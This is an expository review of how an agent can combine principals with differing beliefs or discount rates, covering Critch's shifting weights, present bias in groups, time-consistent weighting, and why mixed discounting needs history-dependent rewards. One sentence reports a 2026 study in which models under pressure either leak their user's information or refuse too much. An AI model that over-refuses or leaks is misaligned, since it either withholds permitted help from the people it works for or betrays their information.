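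Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and does not know how to balance the two. He thinks that if his formula did serious harm, it would probably be because someone simply ran it. Everyone would be excited at the start, because the policy would look good by their own beliefs, but people with inaccurate beliefs would end up doing very badly. He hopes society will not get locked into a system that leaves huge numbers of people with no say in what AI does.

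One remedy is to set a minimum share of the weight for each principal. Suppose the robot never lets Alice's or Bob's share fall below 35%. When the cake turns out to be red, Alice's share rises to 65% instead of 90%. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.65 × 30 = 19.5 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot cuts the cake in half. It does the same with a green cake. This protects both principals from getting no cake, but each now expects 20 instead of 27.

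Filan objected that people already accept institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch replied that many people don't accept the stock market, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests. In his view, the market gives ever more resources to those who are best at predicting it. Filan pointed out that investors who know little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market, but Critch answered that nobody becomes a billionaire that way.

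With shifting weights, a principal who always predicts with the weighted average of the others' beliefs keeps the same share of the weight, much as an investor can hold an index fund. Suppose Alice, Bob and their daughter each have a third of the weight, and Alice gives the post a 60% chance of arriving early while Bob gives it 50%. If their daughter says 55%, her share stays at one third whether the post is early (0.55 out of 1.65) or late (0.45 out of 1.35). This protects principals who know that they are poorly informed, provided the others report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't protect those who are confident and wrong.

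### Sharing information first

Critch wants principals to share what they know before the agent starts to act. He argues that an agent should leave people's preferences alone, but that people can improve one another's beliefs. The cake example shows why they might not share what they know voluntarily. Suppose Bob has visited the bakery and knows that the cake is green, while Alice thinks he is only guessing. If he says nothing, he wins the bet and gets the whole cake, worth 30. If he tells her and she believes him, they have nothing to bet on, and with equal weights the robot cuts the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. Bob therefore gets 10 more by staying silent, while Alice gets 20 less.

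Alice also cannot get the information by offering Bob some of her weight, which is the trade Critch has suggested. Bob expects 30 if he keeps quiet, so he would accept nothing less than the whole cake. A duty to disclose would work better if they agreed on it before either of them went to the bakery. Suppose each is equally likely to be the one who learns the colour, and the other would always bet wrongly. Each then expects 15 under secrecy and 20 under disclosure.

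Critch can imagine informed trade becoming a right, as education is now, though he acknowledges that producing the information would take a lot of work. Filan added that some knowledge is hard to pass on. For example, a podcast guest has a lifetime's experience of how he comes across in conversation, and it is not clear what it would mean to share all of that with the host.

Pitis observes that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than its principals. Suppose the robot has good evidence that red and green are equally likely. By its probabilities, the bet is worth 15 to each principal and the even split is worth 20, so carrying out the bet makes both worse off in expectation. Pitis concludes that people should work to unify the probabilities.

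This concern also motivates Pareto conditions that disregard spurious agreement. But if Alice and Bob trusted the robot's evidence, they would adopt its probabilities and drop the bet themselves. The conflict arises only if they don't trust that evidence, in which case they may not want the robot to overrule them.

### Whether rational people would still disagree

Filan also asked whether the setting makes sense, since Aumann's agreement theorem suggests that rational people who can talk to each other should not keep disagreeing. Suppose Alice and Bob both start out 50% sure that the cake is red, and each receives an independent tip that is right 80% of the time. Alice is told the cake is red and Bob is told it is green, so each is 80% sure of a different colour and both would accept the bet. But once they state their probabilities, each can work out the other's tip. The tips cancel out,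 both return to 50%, and they prefer to split the cake.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge when the conversation ends that Alice's probability of red is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Alice's probability would then be *a* after any private observation that the common knowledge leaves possible. The average over those observations is therefore also *a*, and that average is her probability of red given only the common knowledge. By the same argument, Bob's probability given only the common knowledge is *b*. If they started with the same prior, these two probabilities must be equal, so *a* = *b*. Principals who agreed in this way about everything the agent might observe could use Harsanyi's fixed weights.

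Critch considers the theorem an important starting point but thinks its assumptions of a common prior and common knowledge are nowhere near true of real people. He told Filan that people might reach 0.3 on some measure of agreement where the theorem requires 1. He added that each member of a group can be rational even if the group as a whole is not. In his original paper, Critch notes that his own theorem could hold without full common knowledge, as long as the principals have reached a persistent disagreement that the machine cannot mediate.

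*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) likewise calls a common prior a very strong assumption, because an AI cannot be expected to share one with every person on every task. It drops the assumption and studies approximate agreement, in which several agents' estimates come within a small margin of one another with high probability.

If the principals nearly agree, a long-lived agent's weights still shift, only more slowly. If Alice had put the chance of early post at 52% instead of 60%, and had been right, her odds against Bob would typically have taken about 5,000 deliveries instead of 200 to reach 55 to 1. An agent that made one such observation every second would get there in under an hour and a half.

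### Later work on several principals

In 2020 Critch told Filan that individual researchers had shown interest in his theorem but that no group had taken it up. Two papers from 2026 study agents that deal with several parties whose interests conflict, but neither paper gives the parties different beliefs.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) treats each objective for a language model as a principal that tries to steer the model while it writes. Each principal chooses its incentives by anticipating how the model will respond and what incentives the other principals will choose. The principals therefore keep some influence after the agent has started, a case that Critch and Russell left to future work.

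*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether 13 leading models stay loyal to the person they represent when other people pressure them. None of the remedies it tried eliminated the trade-off between leaking information and refusing too much.

The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* builds more directly on Critch's theorem. It treats weight as a currency that principals can pay one another, and suggests that the agent's decisions could come from bargaining that accounts for what each principal would get without a deal. This would help with Critch's open problem of finding a policy that every principal prefers to no agreement. The post outlines the idea in a few sentences and does not prove that such an agent would keep the advantages of the original rule.

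## Principals who discount the future at different rates

Principals who agree about every probability can still disagree about how much a delay matters. A weighted sum of their utilities can rank plans on any given day, but the ranking may change as time passes, even if nobody learns anything new.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple, Constantine, whose discount factor is 0.5 per period, and Patience, whose discount factor is 0.8. Every reward gives both of them the same immediate utility, and they choose the option with the higher combined discounted utility. Ten units now are worth 10 + 10 = 20, while fifteen units next period are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both rewards are one period further off, the ten units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the fifteen are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to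 wait for the fifteen. But a period later they face the original choice again, and they take the ten.

Neither would do this alone. When the ten units become available, the later fifteen are worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, so he would always take the ten and she would always wait, however far ahead they plan.

Spouses often have reason to discount the future at different rates. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50% more remaining years of life than he can, so savings for old age matter more to her.

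### Why the sum becomes more patient

Seen from today, the group values a unit of utility that arrives in t periods at Σwᵢγᵢᵗ, where wᵢ is principal i's weight and γᵢ is that principal's discount factor. To find the discount factor that the group applies between period t and the next one, divide the next period's value by this one's:

Σ(wᵢγᵢᵗ)γᵢ / Σwᵢγᵢᵗ

This is an average of the principals' discount factors, with principal i's factor weighted in proportion to wᵢγᵢᵗ. That weight shrinks fastest for impatient principals, so the average moves towards the most patient principal's discount factor as t grows.

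| Periods | Constantine's factor | Patience's factor | Couple's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.650 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.685 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.716 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.797 |

The couple will wait one period to get fifteen units instead of ten if their discount factor for that period is above 10/15, or about 0.667. The factor is below that for the first period and above it for every later one.

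Economists call this pattern present bias. A present-biased person is more impatient about near-term choices than about the same choices further in the future, so they plan to wait and then break the plan. Jackson and Yariv prove that a weighted sum is always present-biased if the principals value immediate rewards in the same way and at least two principals with different discount factors have positive weights. A researcher who treated Constantine and Patience as one person would therefore conclude that this person lacks self-control.

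The sum can produce hyperbolic discounting, a formula that psychologists use for impulsive behaviour, even when every principal discounts by a constant factor. Suppose a large population has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same weight. The average of γᵗ is then 1/(1 + t), so the group values a reward at half its immediate value after one period, a third after two and a quarter after three.

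### The theorem of Jackson and Yariv

Other ways of combining preferences, including maximising the utility of whoever is worst off, do not solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv consider any rule that gives the group a smooth utility function over streams of shared consumption. They require the group to prefer one stream to another whenever all its members do. They also require time consistency, by which they mean that adding the same consumption to the start of two streams does not change how the group ranks them, and that periods in which two streams are identical do not affect the ranking. They prove that if the members all have different discount factors, only a dictatorship meets these requirements, meaning that the group's preferences are those of one member.

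The proof begins with a theorem that the economist Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960, which implies that a group that is time-consistent in this sense must maximise a discounted sum with a single discount factor. The rest of the proof shows that this factor belongs to one of the members.

A group that is more patient than all its members can choose to wait when every member prefers the earlier reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the group values 12 units next period at 10.8 and prefers them to 10 now, but Patience values them at only 9.6 and Constantine at 6. A group that is less patient than all its members can take the earlier reward when every member prefers to wait.

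A compromise discount factor between 0.5 and 0.8 also conflicts with unanimity, even though it seems fair. Suppose the couple use the average, 0.65, and consider a change to their plans that gives them 4.1 more units now, 13 fewer next period and 10 more the period after.

| Discount factor | Effect of the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | 4.1 − 6.5 + 2.5 = 0.1 | Better |
| Patience, 0.8 | 4.1 − 10.4 + 6.4 = 0.1 | Better |
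| Compromise, 0.65 | 4.1 − 8.45 + 4.225 = −0.125 | Worse |

Constantine likes the change because it gives him more now, and Patience because it gives her more at the end. A person with a factor of 0.65 cares more about the middle period, relative to the other two, than either of them does. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a change for any factor that no member holds, though the change has to be small when utility is not linear in consumption. The last step of the proof uses a similar construction to show that the group must also share the dictator's utility function for immediate rewards.

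The counterexample needs three periods. With only two, the couple could discount by the average factor and never contradict a unanimous preference, because a stream with more in both periods is better for everyone and any other comparison involves a single trade-off between now and later. The theorem also requires different discount factors, since a fixed weighted sum is time-consistent when everyone has the same factor.

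Jackson and Yariv compare their theorem to Mongin's result on beliefs. A discounted sum resembles an expected utility, with periods as the states of the world and discount factors as the probabilities. In both cases the group needs a single set of these numbers, but its members have different sets, and any set that respects unanimity must be one member's own. The analogy is not exact, and neither theorem follows from the other.

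The group could use a different discount factor for each period instead of a constant one. Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members share a utility function that can take any value, such a group respects unanimity only if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. It is then present-biased unless one member dictates its choices.

### Voting on plans

Duncan Black showed that a group voting on a single quantity, such as a thermostat setting, can settle on the one its median member prefers. But a group voting on plans over time may not follow the member with the median discount factor. In an example by Jackson and Yariv, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. The plans below fit their example and give amounts for three periods.

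| Plan | Amounts | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The most impatient and the most patient voters prefer Late to Level. The two less patient voters prefer Early to Late, and the two more patient voters prefer Level to Early. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite, Level, loses to Late.

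Majority-vote cycles exist whenever a group has at least three members with the same utility function and no majority shares a discount factor. Each voter's discount factors for successive periods form a list: 1, γ, γ² and so on. Lists for different values of γ are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, so one can design a change to the group's plan that gives each voter any chosen small gain or loss. One can then split the voters into three blocs, any two of which form a majority, and choose three changes that each harm a different bloc and benefit the other two. If the gains and losses cancel out, making the three changes in turn returns the group to its original plan, although a majority favoured every step.

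The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states the result for non-dictatorial voting methods in general. Cycles do not arise if the available plans are restricted enough, for example to plans that differ only in how far they move consumption in one direction.

### Earlier results and the discount rate for climate policy

Economists had seen parts of this problem before. Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964 noted how hard it is to find one constant discount rate for a society whose members have different rates. Stéphane Zuber later showed that a planner can combine people's preferences in a stationary and consistent way only if they all have the same discount factor. Zuber lets each person consume something different, whereas Jackson and Yariv consider consumption streams that everyone shares, which rules out many of the comparisons Zuber could use and requires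 a different proof.

The best-known application is Martin Weitzman's "gamma discounting" of 2001, named after the gamma distribution he used for discount rates. A discount rate is the percentage by which value falls each year, so a high rate corresponds to a low discount factor. Weitzman averaged the discounted values that different rates give, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose half of a population discounts at 1% a year and half at 5%. A million dollars of damage in 100 years has a present value of about $370,000 at 1% and $7,600 at 5%, and the average is about $189,000. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $52,000. A single rate of about 1.7% would give $189,000, and for damage in 300 years the equivalent single rate is about 1.2%. The mathematics is the same whether people disagree about the rate or a single planner is uncertain about it.

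Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, applied this idea to the time preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They calculated the cost implied by each person's preferences and found that the average was six times the cost implied by average preferences, and up to 200 times in some of their sensitivity analyses. The study also let people differ in how readily they would shift consumption between periods, so differences in discount rates explain only part of the gap.

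A declining rate creates the same difficulty for governments as for the couple. In the example with rates of 1% and 5%, today's plan discounts the year that begins a century from now at about 1.1%. If the government of that time restarts the schedule, it will discount the same year at nearly 3% and may cancel long-term projects that today's plan relies on.

### An experiment with people as planners

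Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. Sixty participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices between two options, each of which gave payoffs to a group of three. Every choice determined someone else's earnings, not the chooser's own. Participants earned $39 on average, plus $5 for showing up.

The researchers assigned each group member a discount factor and showed participants the discounted values, without delaying any payments. Real delays would have let each person's own impatience influence the results, and students can often offset a delay by borrowing or saving. In one pair of choices, the first two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, while the third member's payoff was always 80.

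| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 next period | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 next period | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 in two periods | 6 | 130 | 136 |

A participant who wants the highest total picks the earlier reward in the first choice and the later one in the second, which is a present-biased reversal. More than a third of participants showed this pattern. A participant who cares only about equality picks the earlier reward both times.

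Across the choices designed to detect reversals, 75% of the 60 participants were present-biased and only one was time-consistent. The rest reversed the opposite way or showed mixed patterns. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality. The published version, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), reports the same proportions.

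Because participants saw discounted values, the experiment is mainly evidence about how people trade off total payoff against equality. Anyone who chooses by adding up the payoffs will look present-biased, whatever they think about time. In additional sessions, however, participants saw streams of tokens and the discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

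### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) accept the mathematics of these results but dispute the conclusion that a group must be time-inconsistent. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines two separate requirements. In the definitions below, c and c′ are any two futures, and a is any outcome that comes first in both plans.

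- **Time consistency:** the group prefers "a, then c" to "a, then c′" today exactly when it will prefer c to c′ tomorrow, after a has happened.
- **Time invariance:** the group prefers c to c′ today exactly when it will prefer c to c′ tomorrow, after a has happened.
- **Stationarity:** the group prefers "a, then c" to "a, then c′" today exactly when it prefers c to c′ today.

Only time consistency ensures that the group will want to carry out its plans. Stationarity alone does not, because it concerns the group's preferences on a single day.

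The couple's choice shows how the properties are related. Suppose that a period is a year and that Constantine and Patience make three comparisons.

| Comparison | Year of decision | Sooner | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 units in year 0 | 15 units in year 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 units in year 1 | 15 units in year 2 |
| C | 1 | 10 units in year 1 | 15 units in year 2 |

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, time invariance the same answer to A and C, and time consistency the same answer to B and C. Any two of these requirements imply the third. The same argument applies to all other futures, so the implication holds for the properties in general. Yoram Halevy made this observation in a simpler setting in 2015.

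With equal weights in year 0, the couple choose the ten units in A and the fifteen in B, so their preferences are not stationary. If they keep equal weights in year 1, they choose the ten in C, as in A. This satisfies time invariance but breaks the plan they made in B. To satisfy time consistency, they would have to choose the fifteen, as in B, which requires their weights to change.

Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance by giving their planner the same utility function at every date. They prove that a group cannot have stationary preferences without a dictator. The group must therefore give up either time invariance or time consistency, but the theorem does not determine which.

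Constantine's and Patience's individual choices also can't show which property they would want the couple to keep. He takes the ten in all three comparisons and she always waits, so each of them has all three properties.

### The weights that keep a group consistent

Millner and Heal work out exactly how the weights must change. Suppose that at date τ the group maximises

Σwᵢ(τ)Vᵢ

where Vᵢ is principal i's discounted utility from date τ onwards and wᵢ(τ) is that principal's weight at the time. They prove that if at least two principals with different discount factors always have positive weights, the group is time-consistent exactly when

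wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0)γᵢ^τ / Σⱼwⱼ(0)γⱼ^τ

Each weight is thus proportional to its starting value multiplied by the principal's discount factor once for every period that has passed. The denominator only makes the weights add up to 1.

To prove this, compare the plans "a, then c" and "a, then c′" at date τ. Principal i values the first plan at Uᵢ(a) + γᵢVᵢ(c), where Uᵢ(a) is the immediate utility of a, and the second at Uᵢ(a) + γᵢVᵢ(c′). The immediate utilities are the same for both plans and cancel out when the group compares them. The group therefore prefers the first plan if

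Σwᵢ(τ)γᵢVᵢ(c) > Σwᵢ(τ)γᵢVᵢ(c′)

One period later, after a has happened, the group prefers c to c′ if

Σwᵢ(τ + 1)Vᵢ(c) > Σwᵢ(τ + 1)Vᵢ(c′)

Time consistency requires these two conditions to agree for every pair of futures, so the weights wᵢ(τ + 1) must be proportional to wᵢ(τ)γᵢ. Repeating this step τ times from the start gives the formula. Conversely, weights that follow the formula make the two conditions equivalent. By the same reasoning, the group is time-invariant exactly when its weights never change.

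The ratio of Patience's weight to Constantine's grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each year. If they start with equal weights, their shares change as follows.

| Years passed | Patience's share | Constantine's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

In year 1, ten units are worth 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × 10 = 10 to the couple. Fifteen units a year later are worth 15 × (0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5), or about 10.3, so they wait as planned.

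More realistic discount factors produce the same result more slowly. If one principal has an annual factor of 0.99 and another 0.95, weights that start equal become 2 to 1 after about 17 years and 62 to 1 after a century.

Critch's rule for principals with different beliefs also multiplies each principal's weight by a number at every step. Under that rule, the number is the probability that the principal gave to the agent's latest observation, so nobody knows in advance whose weight will grow. With different discount factors, everyone can predict from the start that the most patient principal will end up with almost all the weight.

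From the point of view of year 0, Constantine loses less than his shrinking influence suggests. Millner and Heal show that the changing weights lead to the same choices as fixed weights on lifetime utility, which counts everything since year 0 and discounts it back to that year. Constantine's influence shrinks because, when the couple made their agreement, he cared little about later years. In exchange, the plan gave him more of what he wanted in the early years.

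### What re-planning costs

An example in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows what a group can lose by keeping its weights fixed. Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they expand, each pays $1 million and receives no income from the hotel, and after that each earns $6 million a year. Alice's annual discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Applying the paper's payoff formula gives these present values, in millions of dollars.

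| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand the hotel at once and Bob never wants to. The total is highest if they wait two years. But suppose their agent plans again after two years and still gives them equal weights. The hotel is in the same condition, so the same table applies and the agent decides to wait another two years. It never expands the hotel, and the total is 13.50 instead of 14.11.

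An agent that foresees this can avoid it only if it has some way to bind itself. Expanding immediately has the lowest total in the table, so at every date an agent with equal weights would rather put it off, even forever. With Millner and Heal's weights, Alice counts four times as much as Bob after two years. Expanding at that point scores 4 × 11 + 2 = 46, while waiting one more year scores 4 × 10.33 + 3.67 = 45, so the agent carries out the plan.

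Companies face a similar problem when they pay dividends to shareholders who differ in patience. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) notes that even a planner who just adds up the shareholders' discounted dividends is time-inconsistent. The paper therefore studies equilibrium policies, which a planner never has reason to abandon, given what it will do later. Never expanding is one such policy in the hotel example, so an equilibrium can leave the group with less than it could have had.

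Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always achieve the highest total value across the principals with a plan that depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken. An agent that sees only the current state cannot tell how many steps have passed, which is why mixed discount factors are a problem for Markovian rewards. After a certain number of steps, the best plan is to do what the most patient principal wants and use the others' preferences only to break ties.

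To find the plan, their method first works out this long-run behaviour, then calculates what each principal would gain or lose from a departure at each earlier step. An impatient principal's gain shrinks faster with time than a more patient one's loss, so after some point no departure is worthwhile, and the agent can work backwards from there. The method is efficient unless two discount factors are extremely close together. Finding the best plan that ignores the step count is harder, because nobody knows an efficient general method for that class of problems. Designers who leave out the counter to keep an agent simple therefore get a worse plan that is harder to compute.

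### Which property a group should keep

An earlier draft of Millner and Heal's paper, *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), tests the two properties on identical twins. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. On their 60th birthday they inherit a fortune, which a planner divides equally between them. Ten years later Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha.

A time-consistent planner has nothing more to do, but a time-invariant planner ignores the past and transfers money from Bertha to Ada because the two 70-year-olds have unequal savings. Suppose each twin received $500,000 and earns no interest, Ada's annual discount factor is 0.9 and Bertha's is 0.99, and their utility is the logarithm of their spending. Ada will then have about $174,000 left and Bertha about $452,000, so dividing the money equally would cost Bertha about $139,000.

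Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada should take responsibility for her spending and Bertha should not lose out for having been careful. One reason they suggest is that people may still benefit from remembering what they enjoyed earlier. Another is that the date of the inheritance is a natural point to start counting from. Ada also cannot complain that her younger self misjudged her wishes, since a person with a constant discount factor carries out her own plans. A planner who cares about need at every date might still want to help Ada if she had nothing left to live on.

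The practical case for consistency is stronger. If Bertha expects the planner to come back, she has less reason to save. In a 2015 version of the paper, *Collective intertemporal choice*, time-consistent planners achieve the best possible outcome, but time-invariant planners do not. Dividing a shared resource into private property can then do strictly better than leaving it to time-invariant planners, and so can voting on how much to spend on public goods.

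A second surprise inheritance weakens the case for time consistency in the twins' example. Suppose another unknown cousin dies on their 70th birthday and leaves them another million dollars. With the numbers above, a planner who keeps the time-consistent weights gives Bertha 72% of the new money, because Ada's weight has been shrinking for ten years. Most people would probably divide it equally, as they did the first time, but a planner who resets the weights for the second inheritance is no longer time-consistent. A group that adopts changing weights therefore needs to agree which decisions they cover, and an agent that handles new business for its principals every year will face this question repeatedly.

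Millner and Heal defend time consistency only for a fixed group of people. They think time invariance more plausibly describes how successive generations decide, since earlier and later generations have no vote.

Millner and Heal also cite evidence from real households. In 2014, Abi Adams and three co-authors compared models of household spending. They strongly rejected a model in which everyone in a household has the same discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which discount factors differ and weights change as the formula requires. They took this as a sign that differences in patience make households time-inconsistent, but under Millner and Heal's definition, it suggests that many households are consistent.

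The laboratory experiment can be reinterpreted similarly. Its participants made one-off choices on behalf of their groups, as in comparisons A and B, and never revisited an earlier decision, as they would in C. The results therefore show that the participants' preferences were not stationary. To test time consistency, an experimenter would have to give the group the first outcome of its chosen plan and then ask the participant to choose again between the remaining parts of the plans.

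### Economic results since 2024

Some economists accept the conflict and study how a planner might handle it. Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka, in *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner* (2024), model a well-meaning planner who has a self-control problem when combining the preferences of people with different discount factors.

Billot and Qu (2025), in *Stationary altruism and time consistency*, weaken the Pareto condition instead. They show that a society of time-consistent people can be time-consistent without a dictator only if the condition applies solely to comparisons that involve two periods. Society's discount factor is then a weighted average of the members' factors. Constantine and Patience could use 0.65 under this approach, but they would have to reject the three-period change that both prefer. This seems a real loss, since their agreement does not depend on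 a mistaken belief. If the condition also covers comparisons over more periods, society becomes more patient about the distant future than about the near future, as with a weighted sum.

Sprumont's *Two time-consistent Paretian solutions to the intertemporal resource allocation problem* (2025) keeps both the Pareto condition and time consistency. A society that ranks the possible futures after every history is time-consistent exactly when all these rankings come from a single ranking of whole lifetimes. This agrees with Millner and Heal's lifetime reading of the changing weights. Among other conditions on how to rank lifetimes, Sprumont requires that people's discount factors not affect the ranking of streams that stay constant forever.

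An ordinary sum fails this requirement. One unit in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 to Constantine and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to Patience, so she counts for more in any decision about permanent changes. Sprumont's rules first rescale each person's lifetime utility to run from 0 to 1. One rule adds the rescaled utilities, and the other, named after John Nash, multiplies them. Only the first rule is acceptable if the ranking of futures should not depend on history.

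For the couple, rescaling multiplies Constantine's utilities by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.2, so he starts with 71% of the weight and she with 29%. Viewed from year 0, they would now prefer the earlier ten units until the choice is three years away, rather than one year away. If they keep to the consistent weights, Patience overtakes Constantine in the second year and has 81% of the weight after five. Sprumont's requirement is therefore a reason to choose one set of starting weights, but rescaling only delays the point at which the patient partner has more weight.

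## Why mixed discount rates need a reward that depends on history

A planner who gives fixed weights to principals with different discount factors keeps abandoning its own plans. In a reinforcement learning agent, the weights are part of the reward, so avoiding this problem depends on the choice of reward. Pitis proved that no Markovian reward can avoid it in general if the agent must also respect its principals' unanimous indifference. The reward for an action has to depend on what the agent has already done. Pitis, Bailey and Ba derived an earlier version of the theorem in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* and connected it with irrational procrastination in people.

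### Work that always starts tomorrow

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Suppose the agent is a robot shared by Alice, who cares only about work, and Bob, who cares only about play. A day of work is worth 0.3 to Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9 per day. A day of play is worth 0.5 to Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5 per day. The robot gives each of them a weight of 1.

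| Plan | Bob | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The robot decides to play today and start work tomorrow. The next morning its situation is the same, so the same table applies and it decides to play again. It never starts work, and Alice and Bob get the plan with the lowest total of the four.

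As with the hotel, foresight may not help. If the robot expects to play every day from tomorrow on, working today gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.8 and playing gives 1.00, so it plays.

Choosing a different Markovian reward does not help either. Suppose that under some such reward, one day of play followed by work is better than work forever. If both plans begin with an extra day of play, that day earns the same reward in each, and discounting changes the size of the difference between the plans but not which one is better. Two days of play followed by work must then be better than one, three better than two, and so on. A Markovian reward can make it best never to play or never to stop playing, but it can't make one day of play better than every other amount.

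### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers agents with many states and uncertain outcomes, and each principal's discount factor can vary with the state and action. The principals and the aggregate all rank lotteries over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with a policy to follow from there. Pitis places five requirements on these rankings.

- Expected utility: every principal's ranking obeys the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so does the aggregate's.
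- Time consistency, which Pitis calls dynamic consistency: every principal's ranking has this property, and so does the aggregate's.
- Pareto indifference: if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregate.
- Unrestricted domain: the method of aggregation works whatever rewards and discount factors the principals have.
- Sensitivity: every principal's preferences make a difference to the aggregate, so nobody has a weight of zero.

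The last two conditions resemble those in Arrow's theorem, although sensitivity is stronger than the absence of a dictator. Without sensitivity, the robot could do what Alice wants and work forever.

Alice and Bob each satisfy the first two requirements on their own. Together, those requirements imply that the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π has the form

V(s, a then π) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) · E[V(s′, π)]

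where s′ is the next state and E is an average over the states that might follow. Pitis had studied this form in an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which observes that researchers had historically adopted a constant discount rate for practical reasons. It is also the form that Bowling and colleagues derived from their five axioms. The theorem asks whether the aggregate can have this form as well.

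### Expanding the value in two orders

By Harsanyi's theorem, expected utility and Pareto indifference make the aggregate's value a weighted sum of the principals' values. Leaving out a constant, which does not affect the argument,

V = w_A V_A + w_B V_B

There are now two ways to expand the aggregate's value for "a, then π". One can treat the aggregate as a single agent with its own reward R and discount factor γ, and then replace its future value by the weighted sum:

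R + γ w_A E[V_A(s′, π)] + γ w_B E[V_B(s′, π)]

Or one can expand Alice's and Bob's values separately, each with their own reward and discount factor, and add them up afterwards:

w_A R_A + w_B R_B + γ_A w_A E[V_A(s′, π)] + γ_B w_B E[V_B(s′, π)]

Both expressions are the value of the same plan, so they must be equal. Moving the rewards to one side gives

R − w_A R_A − w_B R_B = (γ_A − γ) w_A E[V_A(s′, π)] + (γ_B − γ) w_B E[V_B(s′, π)]

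The left side depends only on today's state and action. The right side also contains π, the policy the agent will follow afterwards, so its total must be the same for every π. But the unrestricted domain includes cases where two policies differ in value for Alice and are equally good for Bob. Switching between them can change the first term but not the second, so the total stays the same only if γ_A = γ or w_A = 0. Sensitivity rules out a weight of zero, so Alice's discount factor must equal the aggregate's. The same argument applies to Bob and any further principals, so they must all share one discount factor.

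In the play and work example, the aggregate has no discount factor. If it had one, putting a day of play before two plans would multiply the difference in their values by that factor.

| Plans compared | Difference if they start now | Difference after a day of play | Factor required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work forever minus play forever | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.1 |
| One day of play then work, minus work forever | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.1 |

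No single number can be both 1.1 and −0.1. The negative factor is the robot's procrastination, since the extra day reverses its preference.

Jackson and Yariv had reached a similar conclusion about groups that share a stream of consumption. Pitis's principals may want entirely different things, as Alice and Bob do here. The result also allows for random outcomes and for discount factors that depend on the action, so it applies directly to the models that reinforcement learning uses.

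### The comparison that leaves out history

The assumption that the reward is Markovian comes from how prospects are defined, not from any of the five requirements. A prospect records a state and a policy but not how the agent reached that state, so the aggregate must give "work forever, starting here" the same rank whether the robot has already played for a hundred days or has just been switched on. The aggregate must also rank prospects that start in different states against one another, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to all of them at once and gives the same weights in every state.

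For the same reason, adding the date to the state is not enough to avoid the theorem. If the aggregate must rank Monday's and Tuesday's prospects on one scale and satisfy Pareto indifference across both, Alice's and Bob's weights do not change from Monday to Tuesday, and the robot still puts off its work.

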